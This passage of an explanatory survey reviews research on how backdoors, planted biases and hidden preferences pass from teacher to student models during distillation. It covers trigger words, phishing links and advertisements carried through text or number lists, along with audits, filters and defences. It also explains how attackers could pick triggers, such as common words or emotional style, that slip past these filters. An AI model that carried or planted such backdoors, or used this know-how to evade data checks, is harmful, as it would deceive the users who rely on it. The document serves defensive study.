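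| 7B → 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% |
| 7B → 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% |
| 7B → 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

The backdoor transferred with fewer triggered prompts when teacher and student started from the same model. When they differed in size, the transfer took more triggered prompts, but the difference didn't limit the attack success rate the student could reach. With 100 triggered prompts, the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher had a higher attack success rate than its teacher.

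The students also did well on ordinary safety tests. Before distillation, the 3B student answered 33.0% of harmful requests. After distillation from the 3B teacher with 30 triggered prompts, it answered 3.5% without the trigger and 66.1% with it. A user who distilled the model to make it safer would conclude from these tests that the training had worked.

Several attacks that had failed succeeded with more training. With only 10 triggered prompts, the ASR of the 3B student of the 3B teacher rose from near zero after eight epochs to about 67% after sixteen. With 30 triggered prompts, the ASR of the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher rose from 0.8% to 80.9% over the same period. The main exceptions were students that were smaller than their teachers and trained with 10 triggered prompts. Their ASR stayed near zero throughout.

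One would expect this slow start and rapid rise from reverse KL. Luo and colleagues used a version that scores only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. A harmful opening token outside those 16 becomes more likely only indirectly, when the loss lowers the probability of other tokens and softmax redistributes it. They also measured how often the teacher and student preferred the same token on triggered prompts. With 10 triggered prompts, agreement rose gradually for eight epochs, then faster, along with the ASR.

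The clean prompts probably slow the transfer too. Before distillation, the 3B student answered 32.5% of harmful requests that contained "SUDO" because it wasn't very safe. After eight epochs with 10 triggered prompts, it answered 2.4%. The student seems to learn first to refuse nearly everything, and this has to be reversed on triggered prompts before the backdoor can work.

Fu and colleagues' students learned the backdoor much faster. Three of their four pairs had a student smaller than its teacher, and about 50 triggered prompts, each used once, were enough for an ASR of at least 31.7%. Luo and colleagues' 3B student, distilled from a 7B teacher, was trained on 50 triggered prompts eight times each and reached only 7.3%. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues scored the whole vocabulary instead of 16 tokens. Their data was also based on general instructions, so it may have contained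 fewer prompts that taught the student to refuse. The teachers, triggers and model families differed as well, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed. No single safe level of trigger exposure applies to every training setup.

The two studies also used different standards for harmful answers. Fu and colleagues counted an answer only if it gave meaningful help with the harmful request. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Their two published examples are mostly nonsense. In one, the student treats "SUDO" as an acronym for five steps of insurance fraud and gives unusable advice. Luo and colleagues' ASRs show that the student stopped refusing, but they may overstate how much help it gave.

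Luo and colleagues also tried to slow the transfer by changing the loss. Scoring only the token the student wrote, instead of its 16 most likely ones, delayed the backdoor in most settings. Their method, Lazy Defense, also caps the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token, so that no single token can cause a large update. It requires no knowledge of the trigger. For the 3B → 1.5B pair with 50 triggered prompts, the ASR after sixteen epochs was 96.1% with 16 tokens, 80.4% with one token and 20.2% with Lazy Defense. For the 3B → 3B pair, however, the ASR was between 67% and 70% with all three methods after twelve epochs. Luo and colleagues conclude that Lazy Defense doesn't reliably prevent transfer. They measured only safety, and a cap on large updates may also slow the learning of useful skills, while training for longer to compensate would give the backdoor more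 time to transfer.

### What the student learns from the data alone

A student may misbehave on the trigger because it inherited the teacher's backdoor, because it reacts to any strange word, or because it learned the rule from the triggered examples in the data. Sumit and colleagues designed their study to distinguish between these explanations.

The teachers refused any request containing the string "tq". The string appeared at a random position in the training prompts for one group of teachers and always at the end for another. The distillation set had 3,000 prompts, and 150 of them contained the trigger, positioned as in the teacher's training prompts. The students were smaller models from the same families: Qwen2.5 (3B to 0.5B), Llama 3.2 (3B to 1B) and Gemma 3 (4B to 1B). They trained on the teacher's written answers and its soft labels, weighted equally, so this was ordinary rather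 than on-policy distillation.

To measure how closely a model responds to the exact trigger, the researchers also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". They defined selectivity as

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the share of prompts with "tq" that the model refuses, and C₁ to C₆ are the shares for the other strings. A model that refuses only on "tq" has a selectivity of 1, and one that refuses equally often on any odd string has a selectivity of 0.

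With the trigger at the end, the Llama teachers refused every prompt containing "tq" and 70.6% of those containing another string, so S = 1.000 − 0.706 = 0.294. Their students refused 96.9% and 5.8%, respectively, so S = 0.969 − 0.058 = 0.911. Distillation slightly lowered the ASR but made the backdoor far more precise and therefore harder to discover.

The table gives the averages for all three families. The last column is for students that trained on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

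| Family and trigger position | Teacher: "tq" / other strings | Student: "tq" / other strings | Teacher's S | Student's S | S without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 100% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
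| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from 150 examples alone as they did with the teacher. An attacker who controls answers as well as prompts can therefore succeed even if the user has carefully vetted the teacher. The teacher made a much bigger difference when the trigger could appear anywhere. Sumit and colleagues suggest that 150 examples are enough to learn a string at the end because it always appears in the same context, whereas a string at a random position appears in 150 different contexts.

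Qwen's small student did not learn the backdoor without the teacher, even with the trigger at the end, and most of the teacher's help came from its answers to clean prompts. Students trained only on the teacher's text, without its soft labels, refused 62% of prompts with "tq", compared with about 10% for students trained without a teacher and 95% for those trained with full distillation. The first two groups saw the same answers in their triggered examples, so the difference between them must come from the 2,850 clean answers. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's writing is easier for a related model to learn than human writing, which leaves the small student more capacity for the few triggered examples.

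Refusals rose sharply with the number of triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, Qwen students refused 7% of prompts with "tq" after distillation with 60 triggered prompts, and 95% with 150. Doubling the number to 300 raised this only to 98%, and the students still refused 44% of prompts with other strings. Sumit and colleagues always used 3,000 prompts in total, so their results don't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters more. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that repetition also matters.

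A student's backdoor may also work with the trigger in fewer positions than its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger "tq" at the end still refused 44% to 89% of prompts when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% when the trigger came at the end. An auditor who found the trigger in the teacher but tested the student only with it inside the instruction would wrongly conclude that the student was safe. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing several positions and training a comparison student without the teacher.

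Low selectivity, on the other hand, helps a defender. A tester can easily catch the Qwen student that refuses 44% of prompts ending in the wrong string by appending random letter pairs to harmless questions. Even the Llama student, which refuses 6% of such prompts, would stand out in a few hundred attempts, because it refuses only about 0.1% of ordinary prompts. The tester would have to guess only the trigger's general form. The method might also work for whole sentences. Qwen students with a sentence about the "regulatory climate" as their trigger refused 96% of prompts ending with it and 56% of prompts ending with other sentences.

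The two on-policy studies include no such comparison. Fu and colleagues tested "atlas" against "map", and Luo and colleagues tested "SUDO" against no added word. Their students may have learned to comply with any prompt that contains a rare or out-of-place word. Such a backdoor would be just as dangerous but easier to find, and testing for it would take only a few more prompts.

### Replacing rare words during distillation

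Fu and colleagues' defence, Difference Gated Distillation, compares the teacher's scores for a prompt with its scores for a paraphrase. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, ignore the common words and treat the remaining rare ones as possible triggers.
2. Replace them with synonyms, with the help of a language model, and check that the meaning is the same.
3. Let the student answer the original prompt.
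4. At each position in the answer, compute the teacher's distribution for the original prompt, p, and for the rewritten one, p′.
5. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, train the student on p′ instead of p.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

s = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p′ ‖ m), where m = (p + p′)/2

If the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 90% with the trigger and 1% after the rewrite, s is about 0.5. Fu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0025, which is so strict that, with two possible words, a shift from 50% to 58% exceeds it.

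They compared the method with four older defences for the Llama 3B pair at 2% exposure. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing words that don't fit their context. It uses a small language model, GPT-2, to compute a sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are. It then recomputes the perplexity with each word left out in turn, and removes any word whose absence lowers it by more than a threshold. In a film review with "tq" inserted, leaving out "tq" lowered the perplexity by 211. Leaving out the name "Jagger" lowered it by 86, so ONION wrongly removed that as well.

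Two of the other defences, clean fine-tuning and fine-mixing, modify the suspect model. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), clean fine-tuning trains all of the model's weights further on clean data. Fine-mixing replaces a random selection of the weights with weights from a clean model before training it in the same way. The last defence is fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues also tested against INK.

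| Defence | ASR | False trigger rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

Difference Gated Distillation has by far the lowest ASR, but it removed the hidden rule only about as well as ONION, a word filter from 2020. The gap between triggered and clean requests measures what the trigger itself adds, and the two methods' gaps differ by 0.8 points, much less than the variation between runs. ONION's ASR is higher because its student answers more harmful requests in general, which an ordinary safety test would reveal. A user would still prefer the Difference Gated Distillation student, which answers 5% of harmful requests,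 to the ONION student, which answers 22%.

The new method also reduces the student's general ability. At the chosen threshold, the student scored 71.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 59.8% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. At a threshold eight times as high, it scored 78.1% and 64.3%, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 40.0%. With a threshold of zero, the student learned almost entirely from the teacher's scores for the rewritten prompts, and its IFEval score fell to 55.7%. Rewrites that preserved the meaning should have lowered the score only slightly, so the synonyms probably change some tasks more than the automatic check detects.

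The comparison also favours the defence because the defence almost exactly reverses the procedure that created the attack. Fu and colleagues built their triggers by picking rare words and using a language model to find synonyms that fit the sentence. The defence looks for rare words and uses a language model to replace them with synonyms. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose a different kind of trigger.

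An attacker's obvious choice of trigger is a set of common words, because the defence skips these in its first step. A combination such as "given", "following" and "sentence" would therefore reach the teacher unchanged. ONION, Qi and colleagues' filter, doesn't depend on rarity in the same way, because a common word in the wrong place also raises the perplexity. In tests on BERT, a text classifier, ONION lowered the attack success rate of randomly inserted frequent words by 45 to 87 points. But it can only detect words that sound out of place, and an attacker can write a natural sentence around the trigger.

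A trigger doesn't have to be a word. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that their method would struggle with triggers based on sentence structure. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional style of the text as the trigger, and its attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time after ONION had filtered news articles. Replacing rare words would probably fail too, since an angry request is still angry with a few synonyms in it. Comparing the teacher's scores across paraphrases could still work if the paraphrase changed the whole prompt, including its tone and structure. But the teacher's answers would then also differ for legitimate reasons, and the loss of ability could be much greater.

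An easier precaution is to ignore any companion data from the teacher's publisher and take prompts from a source that the publisher couldn't have influenced. This helps because rare triggers usually transfer weakly without triggered prompts. It wouldn't stop composite triggers made of common words, which can transfer without the attacker's prompts. It also wouldn't cover the route that Mansurov and colleagues tested, in which the student trains on number sequences or other unrelated text from the teacher.

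## Text written by the teacher as the carrier

A user can collect their own prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train the student on the written answers alone. An attacker then cannot plant triggered prompts, and the student never sees the teacher's probabilities. The user can also read the text before training and remove anything harmful or odd. If the user finds nothing, the backdoor may never have entered the text, or the text may contain something that no reader would recognise as a problem.

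### Why most backdoors never enter the text

A backdoored teacher writes the target only when a prompt contains the trigger. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) planted five existing backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each with three different targets. In 13 of the 15 cases, the ASR was at least 84%. Yet at most 0.45% of these models' answers to ordinary prompts contained the target, and often none did.

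Attacks aimed at a topic instead of a trigger word had the same problem. One made the model praise Donald Trump, but hardly any prompts in public instruction sets mention him. Across the datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of prompts related to a poisoned topic. Poisoning the teacher more heavily wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts.

Liang and colleagues then built an attack that makes the teacher insert the attacker's text into unrelated answers. The attack raised the share of poisoned answers above 50% in most tests, but anyone who reads the data can see the inserted text.

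### A bias that needs no trigger

An attacker can also plant a bias that shows in ordinary answers, without a trigger. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, made models advertise a fictional company called Gibble, for example in summaries of product reviews. Anyone who asks for a review summary is likely to get the advertisement, so this isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, and the bias easily enters the text that the teacher writes.

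The attacker in this study is someone who doesn't control the teacher's training, such as a contractor who supplies a few of the examples a company uses to tune its model. The teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The 2-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The attacker poisoned either 25 examples from one of the student's tasks or 50 spread across them. Both versions require some knowledge of the prompts that the student's developer will use.

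The table shows how often the models' answers advertised Gibble. Models trained without the poison never did.

| Poisoned examples | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, from one task | That task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25, from one task | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50, from many tasks | Tasks in the distillation set | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50, from many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

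Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The increase from 69.4% in the teacher to 76.9% in the student is no larger than the variation between their three runs, but the student also exceeded its teacher with every other bias and pair of models they report. The difference between student and teacher is clear on new tasks.

The difference in the number of poisoned examples may explain this. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples advertised Gibble. If the teacher then advertises it in 69% of its answers to the distillation prompts, the student sees about 3,450 advertisements in 5,000 examples. The student also sees far fewer of the clean answers that taught the teacher that most tasks don't call for an advertisement. Even in the single-task version, the teacher's 25 poisoned examples lead to about 350 in the student's data.

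The student learns the bias from visible text, so the student and teacher don't need to be related. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate of biased answers on new tasks rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. The attack also worked with more harmful content. When a Gemma teacher added a phishing link to 82.8% of its answers on one task, its Qwen student did so in 92.2%. Another teacher wrote password generators with predictable output 75.8% of the time, and its student did so 88.5% of the time.

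### Filters on the wrong dataset

Chaudhari and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on the poisoned examples in the teacher's training data. None of them worked:

- A perplexity filter would have removed the clean answers first. They had an average perplexity of 14.1, against 7.8 for the poisoned ones.
- Three bias detectors looked for toxic language, hurtful phrases and negative attitudes towards groups of people. An advertisement contains none of these.
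- A language model rated each example for bias from 1 to 10, and gave poisoned examples about the same scores as clean ones.

The attacker had one language model write the advertisements and another rate how biased they seemed, then revised the advertisements in response to the ratings. This rater and the defender's were both Qwen2 models, which makes the third result less surprising.

None of these filters was applied to the text that the teacher wrote for the student, where a defender should have a much better chance of detecting the attack. An unknown company that appears in 350 of 500 review summaries would stand out in a simple list of frequent names. A bias without a fixed phrase would be harder to find. In one test, the teacher set 76% of its children's poems in the United States for no reason, and its student set 89% there. Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing rules for each task,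 such as forbidding review summaries from recommending other products, and having a language model check the data against them, but they haven't tested this.

### Traits that pass through number lists

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that lists of random numbers can transmit a bias that even a careful reader can't find in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything else. A student then trains on the lists and, when asked, often names the cat as its favourite animal. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

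The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Nief and colleagues think the student reproduces these choices by adopting the preference behind them. That should work best when teacher and student start from the same base model, because the numbers and the preference are then connected in the same way in both. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished.

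The effect is fragile in other ways too. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard system prompt that the student was trained with. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA.

But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that changing the training method can have the opposite effect. Their Llama 3 students hardly picked up the teacher's preference under the usual method, but did pick it up when the researchers trained only the layer that converts words into vectors. Users therefore can't assume a dataset is harmless just because one student trained on it turned out fine.

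### Triggered refusals mostly stay behind

Mansurov and colleagues tested whether backdoors can pass through number lists, as preferences do. The trigger was the rare word "BadMagic", the number 86465 or 19152, or the common words "name", "difference" and "many", chosen in the style of T-MTB. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts that contained the trigger. The students trained on 3,000 number lists or on 3,000 answers to questions from Dolly, a public instruction set. They learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities for the same text.

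The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the students refused, averaged over two Qwen and two Gemma students.

| Trigger | Before distillation | Number lists, text | Dolly, text | Number lists, probabilities | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| 86465 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| 19152 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 23.1% |
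| Three common words | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

No backdoor passed from teacher to student through text alone. Mansurov and colleagues included numeric triggers because they expected these to suit number lists, and numeric triggers did transfer better than words when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities. One Gemma student refused 35% of prompts containing the trigger 86465, although no number in the lists had more than three digits. The common-word triggers transferred best through the Dolly dataset.

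Knowledge of exam questions did pass from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had them write number lists. Training a small Qwen student on these lists raised its score on unseen ARC questions from 50.0% to 56.3%, while training it on lists from a teacher without the exam training lowered its score to 47.4%. The researchers explain that exam training changes the teacher's answers in general, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger appears.

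The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The ARC scores of the two Gemma students hardly changed after training on number lists. On GPQA, a harder science test, the same small Qwen student scored only 1.5 points higher with the exam-trained teacher than with the ordinary one, a difference of three questions out of 198.

The negative result for backdoors is also limited because most of the tests were single runs and 3,000 examples may be too few. Nief et al. and Hu et al. each used 10,000, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands. Text can carry a backdoor if the prompts contain the trigger, as it did for Sumit et al.'s text-only students.

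### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

Few developers would train a student on number lists, so Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried to hide a preference in realistic data. For instance, they told a Gemma 3 teacher to love the United Kingdom and to answer Alpaca's instructions concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", and every answer in which a language model detected any positive sentiment towards the country. The remaining answers were short and looked harmless.

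Students from other model families, including GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen, still picked up the preference. This was measured by how often a student named the teacher's favourite when asked for its own, such as its favourite country. Students trained on concise answers from a neutral teacher almost never named it.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. The table shows results for three of them, averaged over two versions of GPT-4.1 and four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

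| Defence | Students naming the teacher's favourite |
|---|---|
| Removing 10% of the examples at random | 58% |
| Filtering by a language model that knows the attack and the subject | 51% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 36% |

The informed filter flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Filters based on a model's internal representations of the text, including Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, did no better overall and left every rate at 30% or more. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on poisoned examples of all four subjects. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the rates for the other three subjects between 34% and 56%.

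Paraphrasing had a larger effect than the paper's description of it as marginal suggests. For the smaller GPT-4.1 student, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so a user can't rely on paraphrasing.

The answers that the informed filter did remove suggest how the attack works. Some sound British without mentioning Britain, such as a list of forgotten party supplies that included "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful". Draganov and colleagues suspect that fainter associations of this kind remain in the rest of the data and that different models have learned the same ones. This would explain why the attack works across model families and partly survives paraphrasing. It also fits their finding that answers to open-ended prompts, which leave more room for style, transmit the preference much better.

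The strength of the effect depends on the share of poisoned answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 among 10,000. When a single teacher writes the whole distillation set, that share can be 100%, so mixing in answers from an unrelated source should weaken the effect.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger. A model told to love Reagan rewrote the prompts, and one told to love Catholicism answered them. After training on these examples and an equal number of clean ones, students named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed filter and paraphrasing. Harmless-looking text can therefore carry a trigger, but the attacker has to supply the prompts as well as the answers.

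### Paraphrasing and changing the base model

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers also removes some of what the student should learn. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested paraphrasing on answers that were meant to improve the student's mathematics but came from a teacher with a hidden preference. Rewriting each answer whole reduced the preference to 5%, but the student's accuracy was only 53%. Rewriting the answers in chunks left the preference at 11% and the accuracy at 73%. The rewritten solutions had lost some of the teacher's reasoning, and long ones often became much shorter.

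Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher's helps against preferences hidden in number lists, but not against an advertisement in plain text or Phantom Transfer, because the last two don't depend on a shared base model. The user also loses any advantage of training a student closely related to its teacher.

### Looking for the trait in the data

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that finds hidden preferences without relying on suspicious words. It starts from the idea that if an instruction shaped the teacher's answers, those answers should be more probable when a model receives the same instruction. SALVE therefore looks for the system prompt s that minimises

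L(s) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, n is the number of examples, and p is the probability the unmodified model assigns to the answer.

Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so SALVE first optimises 128 vectors that replace the system prompt, which is much easier than searching over words. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt, and builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest L(s).

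In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, SALVE produced a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. When Hu and colleagues instead gave a language model examples of the data and had it propose prompts, none of them named the animal. SALVE also recovered preferences from data that had hardly changed the students under ordinary training.

Hu and colleagues studied only datasets they had built to carry a hidden effect. They note that a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. A backdoor that changes only a few answers could easily go unnoticed.

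Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look at the changes in the student's weights instead. If the same teacher writes several different datasets, training on each should teach the student a different skill but the same hidden trait. Their method finds the weight change that these training runs share and removes it. It suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of ability, but it applies to teachers and students with the same base model.

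### Auditing the teacher

A user who has the teacher's weights can examine the teacher before using it to generate training text. The simplest audit is to ask about its preferences. When Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference for Reagan questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a language model reviewing the answers flagged them as suspicious in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. The audit worked much less well on the version with a trigger.

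Direct questions reveal a hidden preference only if they touch on the right subject. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, therefore try to make the preference show up whatever the subject. They freeze the weights of the suspect model's public base model and attach a cartridge, a small set of trainable vectors that acts like an invisible prompt. They then train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts so that the base model's probabilities match the suspect model's as closely as possible.

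The cartridge is too small to learn every difference between the two models, so it learns the most consistent one. If that difference is a preference for Fanta, the adapted base model mentions Fanta even where the suspect model would not. A larger adapter would also learn when not to mention it. In a comparison of five sizes, the bias was strongest with a 16-token cartridge.

Talaei and colleagues measured the benefit with Petri, a program that questions a model in many different scenarios. Petri identified a Llama model's secret preference for owls in 37% of sessions before the treatment and 70% after it. For a secret preference for Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. The rates were lower for a Qwen model, rising from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. The researchers had instructed Petri to look for hidden preferences, so an auditor without that instruction might do worse.

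The method needs the suspect model's probabilities and its exact base model, which rules out teachers available only through a company's API. Talaei and colleagues also warn that it may work less well on triggered backdoors, which could spread over many small changes instead of one consistent shift. They tested only preferences, and the 5,000 Alpaca prompts would rarely contain an attacker's trigger.

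## Synthetic images that bring the teacher's backdoor with them

Some users have a trained image classifier but none of the images it was trained on. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, give reasons why a dataset may be unavailable: privacy, ownership, size, or because the data no longer exists. For instance, Facebook's face-recognition network DeepFace was trained on four million confidential photographs.

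In data-free distillation, the user replaces the missing images by training a generator, a second network that produces images with the teacher's help, or by taking images from an unrelated source. One method that does the latter cuts 10,000 patches out of a single large picture. Either way, the user has no trusted images, and only the teacher can label the substitutes.

### How a generator finds the trigger

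Micaelli and Storkey's method, zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT), trains the generator and the student together:

1. The generator turns a batch of random vectors, each with 100 numbers, into images.
2. The teacher and the student classify every image x, and the algorithm computes their disagreement, D(x) = KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)), where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.
3. The generator's weights change once, in the direction that increases D.
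4. The student's weights change ten times, in the direction that decreases D on the same images.
5. The cycle repeats, 80,000 times for CIFAR-10.

The generator therefore keeps producing images on which the student doesn't yet match the teacher. Its early images resemble coarse textures. After about a tenth of the training, most are fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. A student trained only on such images still classified 83.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 91.0% for the same network trained on the full labelled dataset.

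A backdoor produces the kind of disagreement between teacher and student that this procedure rewards. Suppose the teacher gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 on some image and the student gives it 0.7, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes. D is then about 0.12. With the trigger added, the teacher gives the target class 0.99, while the student, which has no backdoor, still gives it 0.03. D rises to about 3.3. If the generator produces something close to the trigger, step 3 pushes it further in that direction, and step 4 trains the student to copy the teacher's response.

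*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, by Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), makes this argument formally. The argument shows that triggered images score highly, but not that the generator will find them. Many other meaningless patterns also make two networks disagree, so an experiment is needed to tell whether the generator finds the triggered ones.

### Ten backdoors and a control

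Hong, Zeng and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor in 10% of its training images, and distilled them into smaller students. As a control, they distilled the same teachers on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs).

| Backdoor | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, ZSKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid in a corner | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
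| Trojan, 3×3 square | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| Trojan, watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 99.6% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| BadNets, plain square | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| L0-invisible pattern | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| L2-invisible pattern | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Sig, stripes over the whole image | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

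The control students were only about 75% accurate, so they would sometimes predict the target by mistake. Even 17.8% is therefore weak evidence of transfer. With ZSKT, three backdoors exceeded 90%.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues also tested CMI and the method that uses patches of one picture. CMI builds on the same disagreement but adds objectives that make the images more realistic. Three to eight of the ten backdoors exceeded 90%, depending on the method. The Trojan watermark reached 99.0% with CMI and 100% with the patches.

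CMI produces more realistic images than ZSKT, but they were no safer. The attack success rate of the plain BadNets square rose from 37.8% with ZSKT to 95.9% with CMI. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, suggest a mechanism that could account for the difference. Many classifiers use batch normalisation, which stores the average and variance of each layer's activations during training. CMI and similar methods, but not ZSKT, reward images that reproduce these statistics, which makes the images resemble the teacher's training data. If that data included triggered images, the statistics describe a mixture of clean and triggered images, and the generator learns to imitate the mixture.

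Hong, Zeng and colleagues observe that the triggers that failed to get through were mostly spread over the whole image, such as Sig's stripes. This is at best a tendency, since Blend also covers the whole image and reached 74.4%.

Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on the dataset and the teacher. On GTSRB's traffic signs, every backdoor tested transferred through ZSKT, perhaps because the signs within a class look so alike. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one cut the BadNets grid's ASR in the student from 96.9% to 4.6%. This single result isn't enough to justify relying on a deeper teacher as a defense, but it suggests that the table's figures could be quite different with other networks.

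### Bad inputs and bad supervision

Hong, Zeng and colleagues name two risks. The first is bad synthetic input, where the teacher steers the generator towards trigger-like images. The second is bad supervision, where the images are clean but the teacher's soft labels for them reflect the backdoor.

The patches were cut from the picture without using the teacher, and no attacker added a trigger to it, yet the BadNets grid still reached 99.6%. The teacher's labels alone were therefore enough to transfer the backdoor. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object has no correct class for a patch of an unrelated scene, and some patches may happen to activate the same parts of the network as the trigger.

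To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered CIFAR-10 images from its outputs on clean ones, then applied it to the patches. The classifier labeled three to four times as many patches "triggered" for a teacher with the Trojan watermark, which transfers, as for one with the L0-invisible pattern, which does not.

The same test on generated images showed no clear difference. The evidence for bad supervision is therefore stronger than the evidence for bad inputs, even though the argument about the generator is more intuitive. The researchers suspect that the cause is more complicated for synthetic images, but they do not identify it.

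### Shuffling the teacher, then searching the student

Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD), has one part for each risk and needs no clean data.

The first part, called Shuffling Vaccine, looks for suspicious images. Each layer of the teacher passes on its results in separate channels, and the defence randomly reorders the channels in the last five convolutional layers. An ordinary image activates many channels, so shuffling ruins the prediction. A trigger tends to activate a few channels very strongly, and the prediction often survives. The defence scores each image by

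s(x) = log KL(p̃(x) ‖ p(x))

where p̃ is the output of the shuffled teacher. A low score means that shuffling changed little, so the image is suspect. In a test on real images with and without a trigger, a triggered image scored lower than a clean one 98.4% of the time.

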